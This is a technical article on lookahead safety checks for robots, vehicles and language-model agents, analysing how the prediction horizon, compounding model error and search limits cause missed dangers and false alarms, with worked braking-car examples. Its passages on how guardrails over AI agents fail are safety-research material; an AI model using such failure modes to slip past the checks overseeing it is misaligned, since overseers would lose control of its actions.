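# When Looking Further Ahead Makes a Safety Check Worse

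## What a lookahead safety check does and why its horizon matters

Before a system carries out a proposed action, a lookahead safety check predicts the action's consequences over a number of future steps, called the horizon, N. It then allows the action, changes it or blocks it. Engineers use these checks on robots, vehicles and other machines whose controllers they cannot fully trust, especially controllers produced by a learning algorithm. The checks are now also used on language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as tool calls or database writes.

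Control engineers call a safety check a safety filter, reinforcement-learning researchers (who train systems by trial and error) often call it a shield, and people who build on language models call it a guardrail. All three have much the same parts. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial, lists a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses the same three parts for generative AI. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies the robotics version to conversational systems, where harm often builds up over many turns that each look acceptable.

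A safety check looks ahead because an action can be harmless while it happens and still make later harm unavoidable. A longer horizon exposes more of these delayed consequences. For an idealised check, there is a short proof that a longer horizon is an improvement whose only drawback is more computing time. Real checks predict with imperfect models, search imperfectly and must finish by a deadline, so a longer horizon can add errors.

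### The predictive safety filter

A design by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, shows the whole mechanism. They built it for reinforcement learning, where the learner tries actions that nobody has vetted. At each time step the learner proposes an input $u_L$, for instance a motor torque. The filter measures the current state $x_0$ and hands an optimiser this problem:

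$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L-u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in T.$$

The check looks for a sequence of N inputs whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed one. The model $f$ predicts each state from the one before. Every state must meet the constraints $X$ (an angle limit, say) and every input the constraints $U$ (the strongest torque the motor can give). The last state must lie in the terminal safe set $T$, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car among stationary obstacles, $T$ could be the states in which the car is stopped and touching nothing, with the parking brake as the controller. The original problem also requires the plan to stay inside the region where the model is trustworthy.

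The sequence that the optimiser returns is the backup plan. Usually only its first input is applied before the filter measures the real state and solves the problem again. This replanning comes from model-predictive control (MPC), the standard engineering method of controlling a system by repeated short-range optimisation. The filter therefore establishes that a safe sequence of inputs will still exist after this one action, without predicting what the learner will do next.

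If some backup plan can start with $u_L$, the minimum is zero and the proposal goes through unchanged. If backup plans exist but none starts with $u_L$, the system receives the nearest input that does start one. If no sequence of N inputs meets all the conditions, the problem is infeasible, and the filter solves it again with horizon N−1. A solution must exist because the system has executed only the first of the N inputs in the previous step's plan, and the other N−1 still lead to the terminal safe set. If the N-input problem is infeasible again at the next step, the filter uses horizon N−2, and so on until the system reaches the set and the known controller takes over. Other checks use a different fallback, such as an emergency stop or a refusal.

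That "must" holds only if the model is exact. For an approximate model, Wabersich and Zeilinger require the plan to keep a safety margin that widens with each step. The guarantee then weakens to safety with a chosen probability, provided the model error stays small enough.

The filter was tested in simulation on a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing from hanging to upright. Swinging past 185 degrees, 5 degrees beyond upright, counted as a violation. The horizon was 20 steps. In the terminal safe set, the pendulum was within 30 degrees of straight down and moving no faster than 30 degrees per second, with the motor off. Every proposed torque therefore had to leave the pendulum able to return to that set within 20 steps. After eight episodes (30 seconds of experience), the learner had swung the pendulum upright without a violation, and the filter stepped in less often as the model improved.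 Without the filter, the same learner violated the constraints. This is one simulated example at one horizon, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how to choose the horizon.

### A braking car

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 4 s and 40 m to stop. Suppose a stationary obstacle lies 45 m ahead, the car cannot steer around it, and the proposed action is to keep the present speed for another 0.5 s. That action makes a collision unavoidable, because it uses up 10 m and leaves only 35 m for braking. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the obstacle about 3.1 s after the action begins, at roughly 7 m/s.

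The two checks compared here use an exact model and assume the car brakes as hard as possible after the proposed half-second. The collision-only check tests whether the car can avoid a collision within the horizon. The stop-required check also requires the car to be at a standstill by the end of the horizon. This requirement is the predictive safety filter's terminal safe set in its simplest form. The table also gives their results for the same action with the obstacle at 60 m, where the action is safe because the car would stop after 50 m.

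| Horizon | Collision-only, 45 m | Stop-required, 45 m | Collision-only, 60 m | Stop-required, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | admits (wrong) | blocks | admits | blocks (wrong) |
| 3.5 s | blocks | blocks | admits | blocks (wrong) |
| 4.5 s | blocks | blocks | admits | admits |

With a 3 s horizon, the collision-only check misses the danger because its prediction stops a tenth of a second before the collision. At that point the predicted car has covered 44.4 m and is still moving, but has not hit anything. When the check runs again half a second later, with 35 m to go, it finds that every plan ends in a collision, by which time it is too late to avoid one.

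With a 3 s horizon, the stop-required check blocks the action because a car at 20 m/s cannot stop within 3 s. It would block the same action on an empty road, and it would find no acceptable plan even if the driver braked at once.

Both checks become more accurate as the horizon lengthens. The action is fatal for any obstacle nearer than 50 m. The collision-only check wrongly allows it when the obstacle is between 44.4 and 50 m away at a horizon of 3 s, between 47.5 and 50 m at 3.5 s, between 49.4 and 50 m at 4 s, and never at 4.5 s. The stop-required check blocks the action at every distance for horizons up to 4 s, and is correct at every distance from 4.5 s on.

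### Why a longer horizon cannot hurt an ideal check

The pattern in the table is general. Let $S$ be the set of truly safe states, those from which some endless sequence of actions keeps every constraint. Kerrigan (2000), in *Robust constraint satisfaction*, states that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts inside an invariant set, which is a set that suitable control can keep it in forever. $S$ is the largest such set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes if and only if the proposed action would take the system out of $S$. No practical check computes $S$ exactly for a complicated system. A check with a finite horizon approximates $S$ with a set that either contains it or lies inside it.

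The outer approximation is $A_N$, the set of states from which some plan satisfies the constraints for N steps. Any plan that works for N+1 steps also works for N steps if we drop its last action, so $A_{N+1}$ lies inside $A_N$, and the sets can only shrink or stay the same as N grows. A plan that works forever also works for N steps, so $S$ lies inside every $A_N$.

The sets $A_N$ shrink all the way down to $S$ if the model is continuous, the constraint set is closed, and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded. To see why, take a state that belongs to $A_N$ for every $N$. For each $N$, the first actions of its successful $N$-step plans form a closed, bounded, non-empty set. Each of these sets contains the next, so at least one action belongs to all of them. That action leads to a state that again belongs to every $A_N$. Repeating the step gives an endless safe sequence, so the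 original state is in $S$.

The approximation from inside is $B_N$, the set of states from which some plan keeps the constraints and reaches the terminal safe set $T$ within N steps. A plan that arrives within N steps arrives within N+1, so these sets can only grow. From $T$ the known controller keeps the system safe for ever, so every state in $B_N$ is truly safe. Together:

$$B_N \subseteq B_{N+1} \subseteq S \subseteq A_{N+1} \subseteq A_N.$$

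A proposed action takes one step and leads to a next state. The collision-only check admits the action if that state is in $A_{N-1}$, the stop-required check if it is in $B_{N-1}$, and a perfect filter if it is in $S$. The collision-only check therefore errs only by admitting fatal actions, and the stop-required check only by blocking safe ones. If the model and search are exact, a longer horizon can remove errors from either check but never add new ones.

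The predictive safety filter requires the plan to be in $T$ exactly at step N, not just at some point within N steps. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) defines the N-step controllable set the same way. Under this definition, $B_N$ grows only if the known controller also keeps the system inside $T$, so that one can append a step of it to any plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the controller satisfy the constraints, and let it leave $T$. For example, a pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outward leaves their box in the next instant. Their problem can therefore be feasible at one step and infeasible at the next even with a perfect model, and they need the shrinking-horizon rule to cover the infeasible steps.

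Algorithms use both inclusions. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) contrasts "outside-in" methods, which start from the allowed region and cut it down, with "inside-out" methods, which start from a small invariant set and grow it. How much the set grows depends on $T$. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, gives the two extremes. If $T$ is a single resting point, the set of feasible starting states grows with the horizon N. If $T$ is already the largest invariant set, the feasible states are exactly $T$ at every horizon. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) proves that the safe set its method certifies at a short horizon lies inside the one it certifies at a longer horizon, but only while a design parameter stays below a limit that falls in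 proportion as the longer horizon grows.

### How long is long enough

A collision-only check may stop making errors altogether once its horizon is long enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the condition for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it ends in one. The car 35 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is in such a state. They assume that there is a number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions produces a violation within $H^*$ steps.

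Under this assumption, $A_{H^*}$ equals $S$. A state outside $S$ is either already a violation or irrecoverable. From an irrecoverable state, every plan leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, so $A_{H^*}$ excludes it. Checking a proposed action takes one more step, for the action itself. With half-second steps and speeds up to 20 m/s, $H^*=8$ for the car (the 4 s of braking), so the check needs $N=9$, which is the 4.5 s in the table. A longer horizon does not improve an ideal check.

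With a shorter horizon, the errors can be large. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter with a one-step horizon. Its theorem bounds the probability that the next state violates a constraint, provided that the filter's problem is feasible, but does not guarantee that the problem will remain feasible afterwards. On the car, a check of this kind that looked half a second ahead would allow "keep speed" until the obstacle was 10 m away.

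The condition can also fail outright. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, agrees that a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough among stationary obstacles. With moving obstacles, the robot may have to stop and then back away. If an object comes towards the example car at 10 m/s and will not slow down, the car needs (20+10)²/(2·5) = 90 m of clearance instead of 40, and the escape takes 6 s instead of 4. Fraichard argues that, in general, the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future, so no finite horizon guarantees safety. Museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems, despite breaking one or more of Fraichard's safety criteria. Fraichard conjectured that people had avoided the robots, in which case the lack of collisions is little evidence that the robots' own safety checks were adequate.

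Even where $H^*$ exists, the designer rarely knows it. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) makes a similar point about MPC. A sufficiently long horizon keeps the problem feasible forever without a terminal set, but in general nobody knows how long that horizon is, and it may be too long to compute in time. A terminal safe set removes the need to know this length but causes false alarms. The same paper warns that using only resting states, which is the easy option, may drastically shrink the region in which the controller can operate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes larger terminal sets that also include moving states with a safe continuation, but notes that a robot in an unfamiliar place has to construct the set on the spot. According to *Policy Library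 CBF* (2026), practitioners often omit the terminal constraint when it is hard to construct, because the controller works well in practice without it. However, omitting it leaves the controller with a collision-only check, which can miss dangers.

### Three quantities that share a name

Thomas and colleagues also use "horizon" for the length of a training rollout, H, and the literature often uses the word in more than one sense. During training, their algorithm generates imagined experience by running its learned model for H steps from recorded states. Once trained, the policy acts directly, with no lookahead. They want H to exceed $H^*$ so that imagined trajectories reach the violations that bad actions cause, but they warn that a larger H lets prediction errors compound over more steps. They tried 5 and 10 and found 10 slightly better. This result concerns the experience used for training,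 so it doesn't show that a runtime check with N=10 beats one with N=5.

The third quantity is the time window of a failure label. Someone marks each moment in a set of recordings as "failure within the next ten steps" or "no failure" and trains a classifier on these labels. The classifier produces one number from the present state without predicting any intermediate states. Widening the window from ten steps to fifty changes what that number estimates and makes more of the recorded moments count as positive, but it adds no prediction steps or search. Increasing N, by contrast, lengthens the chain of predictions and enlarges the search for a plan each time the check runs. Evidence about one of these quantities can only suggest what to look for in another.

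### What real checks lack, and four ways to be worse

The proof that a longer horizon cannot hurt relies on an exact model, an exactly known starting state, a search that finds a plan whenever one exists, a terminal safe set that is in fact safe, and a world that does not change during the computation. Each of these assumptions fails in some cases. Models have errors, which usually grow along the plan because each prediction feeds the next. The margins that designers add to allow for this error can rule out every plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, requires "fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds" and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. It also describes giving each batch of proposed actions an expiry time, after which the batch may not run without a new check.

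The search is inexact in most complex systems. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) draws candidate plans at random, so it can fail to find a safe plan that exists. It therefore accepts an imperfect filter, but allows it to override an action only when a random draw would have had at most a small chance ε of yielding a safe plan. The scene also changes. *Policy Library CBF* guarantees safety only over a finite horizon because the robot knows only the surroundings it currently perceives, and guaranteeing safety indefinitely would require strong assumptions about the rest.

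Once these assumptions go, a longer horizon can make a check worse in four ways, and one number cannot capture them all.

The check can miss more dangers, allowing actions that lead to harm. The 3 s collision-only check does this with the obstacle at 45 m because it doesn't look far enough ahead. A long-range check can also do this if its model overestimates how strongly the brakes will slow the car. The check can also raise more false alarms, blocking actions that would have been safe, as the stop-required check does at 60 m. Any evaluation has to count both kinds of error, since a check that blocks every action misses no dangers.

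The rate at which the check hands control to its fallback is another measure, distinct from the false-alarm rate. A filter can slightly correct a harmless action without using the fallback, and the fallback can be the right response to a real emergency. But fallbacks carry their own risks, such as an emergency stop in fast traffic, and a system that spends much of its time in fallback is not performing its task. Lost task performance is also separate from safety, so a controller that earns a higher reward with a longer horizon is not necessarily safer.

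Finally, a longer horizon can delay the answer. The example car has 45 m of road and needs 40 m to stop, so it has 5 m to spare, which it covers in 0.25 s at 20 m/s. If the check takes longer than that to compute while the car holds its speed, it can correctly return "brake now" after the car has lost the room it needs to stop.

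## How prediction errors grow with each step

A lookahead safety check feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so an error at step 3 carries through to step 30, though it may shrink or grow along the way. Researchers call this compounding error.

### The standard bound

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the model. After k steps with the same actions, the system is really in state $x_k$ and the model predicts $\hat x_k$. The bound needs two assumptions. A single prediction is never off by more than ε. And the true dynamics never stretch a difference by more than a factor L: if two copies of the system start a distance d apart and receive the same action, they are at most Ld apart one step later. Then

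$$|\hat x_{k+1}-x_{k+1}| \le |\hat f(\hat x_k,u_k)-f(\hat x_k,u_k)| + |f(\hat x_k,u_k)-f(x_k,u_k)| \le \varepsilon + L\,|\hat x_k-x_k|.$$

The ε is the new error that the model makes at this step, and the other term is the old error as the dynamics carry it forward. From an exactly known starting state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after k steps

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

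Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give the same sum, with an L that describes the learned model instead of the true system. For ε = 2 cm it comes to:

| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 cm | 13 cm | 19 cm | 20 cm |
| 1 | 2 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm | none |
| 1.1 | 2 cm | 32 cm | 3.3 m | none |

With L = 0.9, old errors shrink at each step, so the total error levels off even though the model keeps adding new ones. With L = 1.1, nine-tenths of the error at step 30 accumulates after step 10. Any error in the measured starting state also grows by a factor of $L^k$, so a 2 cm error at the start adds 35 cm to the prediction error by step 30.

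Some systems have no useful L. If a robot's foot just touches a step in one copy of the world and just misses it in the other, a difference of a millimetre determines whether the robot falls. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such discontinuities, which are common wherever objects make contact, among the reasons long rollouts are brittle.

### Why the bound is often loose

The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, because L is the largest stretch in any direction anywhere in the state space and most errors point in some other direction. One-step errors can also cancel. If they are independent, typically 2 cm, and as often positive as negative, they add up like a random walk. After 30 steps the typical error is then about 11 cm for L = 1, compared with a bound of 60 cm, and about 76 cm for L = 1.1, compared with a bound of 3.3 m. Systematic errors don't cancel,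 because they have the same direction at every step, as when a model overestimates a car's brakes.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) shows how loose the bound can be. Its world models predict the state of a network of 50 connected nodes, which can stand for agents, tools or tasks. Song and Cai estimated the growth factor from the network's connections and the model's learned weights, and got averages between 8.7 and 225 per step, depending on the shape of the network. At 8.7, the bound after 32 steps is about 10²⁹ times the one-step error, but the measured error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. The median error was lower at step 32 than at step 1 for five of the six model types, and rose from 0.58 to 0.99 for the sixth, a plain graph convolutional network. The simulated system damps disturbances, which a worst-case factor does not capture. However,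 a safety check also has to handle bad runs, which medians can hide. On one kind of network, rollouts diverged under all three random seeds.

Errors can also grow when the model has nothing left to learn. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) analyzes a linear system with random disturbances. Even with the best possible one-step prediction, the error grows with every step, because the dynamics carry earlier disturbances forward and each step adds a new one. If the dynamics are nonlinear, applying the average one-step prediction twice does not give the average outcome after two steps.

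### When predictions leave the training data

The bound uses a single ε for the whole rollout, and ε must hold at the predicted states as well as the real ones. A learned model is accurate where it had training data. Once a predicted state drifts away from that data, the next prediction is likely to be worse, which pushes the rollout further off.

Even when the system is stable, the error bound can grow without limit if the one-step error increases away from the training data. Suppose the true trajectory stays within the training data, and the one-step error rises by c for each unit of distance from that data. The new error at each step is then at most ε + c times the error so far, and the growth factor becomes L + c. With L = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the growth factor is 1.1, so the bound no longer levels off at 20 cm and reaches 3.3 m at step 30.

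There is good evidence that a model's one-step error is higher on data unlike its training data. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023), in *Live in the Moment*, studied a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps retraining its model on recordings from all its past policies. On simulated robots, they compared the model's error on those recordings with its error on 1,000 fresh transitions from the current policy. The error was higher on the fresh transitions, even when the model was trained to convergence. A safety check faces the same problem when the policy it supervises keeps learning, or when its backup plans use manoeuvres that are rare in its model's training data, such as emergency braking.

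Comparisons between two ways of training a model come closer than that study to showing that rollouts drift away from the data by themselves. The usual method, teacher forcing, supplies the true previous state at every step, so the model is never trained on its own flawed output. The alternative is to train it on its own rollouts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared the two on ten recorded episodes of a four-legged robot. One step ahead, the teacher-forced model was slightly better. At 368 steps, its error was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained model, which had the lower error in all ten episodes. With longer training, the teacher-forced model's error at that range was 1.66 times the error from assuming that the robot stays in its last state. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar difference for generated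 video. Beyond the 4-second training window, a model trained only on clean frames scored about ten times worse on image quality than one trained on imperfect frames, though this score doesn't show whether the predicted events were right.

Rollout training also optimises long-range accuracy directly, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from less drift. *SkyJEPA* (2026) isolates the effect of drift better. At the same point in a quadrotor's flight, it compares the model's error when starting from its own prediction with its error when starting from the true state. Early in the rollout, starting from its own prediction was no worse. Around step 30, the error was growing by about 0.14 per step for the baseline model and about 0.06 for *SkyJEPA*'s own model, which predicts a compressed form of the state.

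### What predicts the growth

The broadest set of measurements comes from Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), who studied which properties of a control problem make errors compound in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They began with an artificial linear system whose stability they could set exactly through its eigenvalue, ρ. Disturbances eventually die out if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The researchers trained neural networks on 100 trajectories, tested them on others, and varied one property at a time. They then repeated parts of the study on a simulated pole on a cart, robot arm and quadrotor, and on recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real four-legged robot.

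The system's dynamics affected error growth most. For clearly stable systems, the error soon leveled off. As ρ approached 1, the error grew quickly, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. More random noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 numbers to 81 did not make it grow faster either, as long as the dynamics stayed equally strong. The choice of model had a less consistent effect, and the ranking of model types changed from one system to the next. On the linear system, a simple linear model and a baseline that always predicted zero both did about as well as the neural networks.

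Lambert and colleagues warn that in most cases the error levels off only after the predictions have become useless for control, so the levelling-off usually doesn't help with long horizons. Prediction errors grow fastest for unstable systems, such as a balancing machine or a quadrotor, which also leave a safety check little room for a late correction.

Lambert and colleagues measured the one-step error from the true state at each moment of a trajectory, and it did not rise with time. In the simulated robot tasks it fell, because the controllers were bringing the robots to rest at their targets. This only partly answers the question about drift, because they measured the error from true states, while a rollout's problems arise at predicted states. They left shifts in the data distribution to future work.

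On the real quadrotor, a model trained on data recorded at a lower frequency was clearly more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. A safety check that must predict two seconds ahead may therefore do better with a few long steps than with many short ones, if it doesn't need to detect what happens between steps.

More recent measurements also suggest that error growth depends on both the system and the model. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models on isolated physics tasks. One model's error was low at short range and then grew exponentially, while the errors of three others stayed flatter. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell as the horizon increased, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

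### From a wrong state to a wrong verdict

A safety check only has to predict which side of a constraint the future state will be on, so a prediction error doesn't matter unless it is larger than the true distance from that constraint. An error towards the safe side can make the check miss a danger, and an error towards the unsafe side can cause a false alarm.

The braking car from the previous section is travelling at 20 m/s, and the proposed action is to keep that speed for another half-second before braking. If the model's estimate of the car's braking deceleration is off by 0.5 m/s², the predicted position will be wrong by 0.25t² metres after t seconds of braking. That is 6 cm after half a second and 4 m after four seconds. The predicted position can be too far forward or too far back.

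- **Brakes overestimated.** The model has 5 m/s² and the real brakes manage 4.5. The model predicts a stop after 50 m, but the car needs 54.4 m.
- **Brakes underestimated.** The model has 4.5 m/s² and the real brakes manage 5. The model predicts 54.4 m, but the car needs only 50 m.

Put the obstacle at 52 m. With overestimated brakes the action is fatal, and with underestimated brakes it is safe.

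| Horizon | Overestimated, collision-only | Overestimated, stop-required | Underestimated, collision-only | Underestimated, stop-required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | admits (wrong) | blocks | admits | blocks (wrong) |
| 4 s | admits (wrong) | blocks | blocks (wrong) | blocks (wrong) |
| 4.5 s | admits (wrong) | admits (wrong) | blocks (wrong) | blocks (wrong) |

Every verdict is wrong at a horizon of 4.5 s, where both checks were perfect with an exact model, and half are right at 3.5 s. With the obstacle at 45 m or 60 m, the same brake error would not affect the verdict at a horizon of 5 s, because both models correctly predict whether the car can stop in time. The error changes the verdict only for obstacles between 50 and 54.4 m away.

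A longer horizon makes the collision-only check stricter and the stop-required check more permissive, and not only for cars. This happens with a wrong model for the same reasons as with an exact one, but a wrong model removes the guarantee that the truly safe states lie between the two. If the search is exact and the model's early predictions don't depend on the horizon, extra steps can add only false alarms to the collision-only check and only missed dangers to the stop-required check. A false alarm can still lead to harm if the fallback is poor. In several tests in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), very long safety horizons increased violations, which the paper attributes to accumulated model error and a controller that could not always guarantee safety.

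Learned models do not all err in the same direction. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) replayed recorded driving actions through a world model and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The average error rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. The model overestimated how often the car would crash or leave the road, because its training data contained few such events and it modelled them poorly. A safety check built on that model would tend towards false alarms. In *LeHami* (2026), two ordinary predictors of a weight on a spring matched the timing of the real motion but made the swings too small, and this damping accounted for about 80% of their position error. An error of this kind would often make a check miss a real danger, because the predicted motion would stop short of a danger at the far end of the swing.

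Average error can hide these errors. *AnyGoal* (2026) notes that an image-generating model can have low rollout error and still miss a small change that the task depends on. For language-model agents, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that several models detected far fewer of the risky cases at longer horizons, while their overall accuracy barely changed.

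Many learned checks add another source of error because they pass the predicted image to a second network that labels it safe or unsafe. *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (2024) points out that distorted predictions no longer look like the images that network was trained on, so its labels become less reliable too. A designer can trade one kind of error for another. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) used a more cautious value from the forecast range, which led to fewer missed violations but more false alarms. This trade may be worthwhile, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

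### What replanning can fix

When steering, a robot does not have to execute a 30-step plan blindly. It can replan at each new observation, which discards the accumulated prediction error. A robot that corrects its course every tenth of a second can therefore follow a path well with a mediocre model.

Replanning helps less with a delayed hazard. The check has to decide while an escape still exists, so its verdict depends on the far end of the rollout. With L = 1.1 and ε = 2 cm again, the position 30 steps ahead is uncertain by up to 3.3 m. If the check can wait 20 steps, the same position is only 10 steps away and the uncertainty falls to at most 32 cm. But the check can't wait if the last chance to escape is now. The uncertainty at decision time depends on the number of steps between the last chance to avoid the hazard and the hazard itself, and replanning can't reduce that number.

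Observing the state doesn't correct the model either. The car with overestimated brakes keeps its speed for half a second, and the check then correctly measures 42 m to the obstacle. The model predicts that braking takes 40 m, so the situation still looks safe. The car brakes as hard as it can but hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists returning to observed evidence among several remedies that help with compounding error but don't eliminate it.

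### Predicting the whole sequence at once

If feeding predictions back into the model makes errors grow, one remedy is to use a sequence-level model, which predicts all the future states at once. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) tested a version based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The model takes the current state, the first action and a target for the total reward, and predicts the whole series of later states and rewards. Ding used it to train policies on nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, and compared it with a conventional one-step model.

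With the one-step model, returns on most tasks peaked at a rollout length of one or two steps and then fell. With the diffusion model, they did not drop off in rollouts of up to 31 steps. On a scale where 1 is expert level, Ding's average over the nine datasets rose from 0.53 at one step to 0.59 at 31 steps for one learning algorithm, and from 0.47 to 0.58 for another. Ding tested the one-step model only up to five steps, so the results don't compare the two models on longer rollouts.

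Ding measured prediction errors on one walking task and found that the one-step model was more accurate at step 2, but the diffusion model was more accurate from step 5 onward. At step 2, the squared error was 0.036 for the one-step model and 0.105 for the diffusion model. At step 8, it was 1.49 for the one-step model and 0.51 for the diffusion model, even though the one-step model was given the true action at every step and the diffusion model was given only the first. A safety check that looks three steps ahead would therefore work better with the one-step model.

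This is still some way from a safety result. Stable returns don't mean accurate predictions. The average state error was about 0.87 for the models that predict short sequences and about 4.8 for those that predict up to 31 steps. Because the model is given only the first action, it also can't test a particular backup plan. It predicts what tends to follow that action given the target reward, and Ding sets the target above what the data contain to get optimistic futures. That may help a learner find better behaviour, but it would bias a safety check towards judging actions safe.

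Song and colleagues' model takes the whole series of actions as input and returns the whole series of states in one call, so it could in principle check a given plan. They use it mainly to train a policy, which then acts without lookahead. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) raises a more general objection to predicting a trajectory in one pass. This approach stops errors from feeding into later predictions, but the model must learn the effect of every combination of actions, of which there are vastly more than single actions, and its predictions of distant states can still be unreliable.

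A more modest remedy is to keep the one-step model but change how it is trained. In *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained models to minimise a weighted sum of the prediction errors from 1 to h steps ahead. They tested values of h up to 10 on eight datasets from three simulated systems. When the observations were noisy, predictions over the next 50 steps improved clearly on most datasets.

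Benechehab and colleagues trained controllers on only one task, swinging up a pole on a cart. Even when they tuned the weights for return, returns rose only slightly for h = 2 and h = 4 and did not rise for h = 10. With 1% noise, there was no gain. This evidence comes from a single task and measures return rather than safety, but it is still a reason to be cautious about choosing a safety check's model by its average long-range accuracy.

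*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model, to limit how far a predicted state can move in one step. The predicted state's distance from the start then grows at most linearly with the horizon, instead of exponentially. However, a prediction within this limit can still be on the wrong side of a constraint.

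### The theoretical case for models

Compounding error has given model-based methods a bad name compared with model-free ones, which learn a policy or an estimate of long-run reward without predicting states. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory does not support this. A standard result bounds the error in a policy's predicted total reward by

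$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{average one-step error}),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and γ is the discount on future rewards. The factor 1/(1−γ) plays the part of the horizon: for γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The error therefore grows linearly with the horizon, with no power of L. Most methods that learn from single steps do no better than linear, including many model-free ones, and popular model-free methods often have quadratic growth when they are used to find a good policy.

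Both this result and the exponential bound can hold because they measure the one-step error differently. Jiang's measure compares probabilities. If the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 1 percentage point, simulated and real trajectories can be paired so that at most 1% of the pairs separate at each step, and at most 30% have separated after 30 steps. The predicted probability of a collision within those steps is therefore off by at most 30 percentage points, however unstable the system is.

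Most learned models don't satisfy that condition. A model that predicts a single next state and is always 2 cm off never produces the true state, so by this measure its error is already the largest possible at the first step. Jiang suggests that the real reason for the bad reputation is that practitioners train models to minimise squared distance, which the theorem does not cover, and the models then produce states that could never occur in reality.

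Jiang adds that squared distance is justified when the quantity of interest changes smoothly with the state, since a small error in the state then causes only a small error in the result. Many rewards change smoothly, but a safety verdict flips from safe to unsafe at the constraint. A check can predict the clearance in metres, which is smooth, but it must still compare that number with zero to reach a verdict.

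## What experiments on rollout length found

A longer rollout shows more of the future but also carries more error, so researchers have to find the best length by experiment. Most of these experiments come from reinforcement learning, where a learned model is used either to produce imagined experience for training a policy or to plan while the system operates. Planning is much closer to a lookahead safety check than training is. At every step, a planner compares predicted futures and picks an action, and like a safety check, it has to decide immediately using predictions from the current state.

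These experiments measure return (the total reward collected in an episode) or the share of tasks completed. In most of the benchmarks, simulated robots earn reward for running, reaching or balancing and have no safety constraints to violate, so the results are only indirect evidence about missed dangers and false alarms.

### Short rollouts that start from real states

Some earlier training methods started every imagined trajectory at the beginning of the task and ran it entirely inside the model. A 1,000-step task required 1,000 predictions in a row, so researchers often shortened the tasks. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed branched rollouts instead. The algorithm stores every state that the system actually visits, picks stored states at random, and runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each one. The policy learns from these imagined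 steps. Because the stored states come from all parts of the task, k can be far smaller than the length of the task.

Janner and colleagues derived a guarantee for this scheme. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's error on the data it learned from, measured as a difference between predicted and true probabilities. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the older policy that collected the data. With largest reward $r_{\max}$ and discount γ, and with like terms collected, the true return is at least the return in the branched rollouts minus

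$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+2\varepsilon_\pi+k(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)\right].$$

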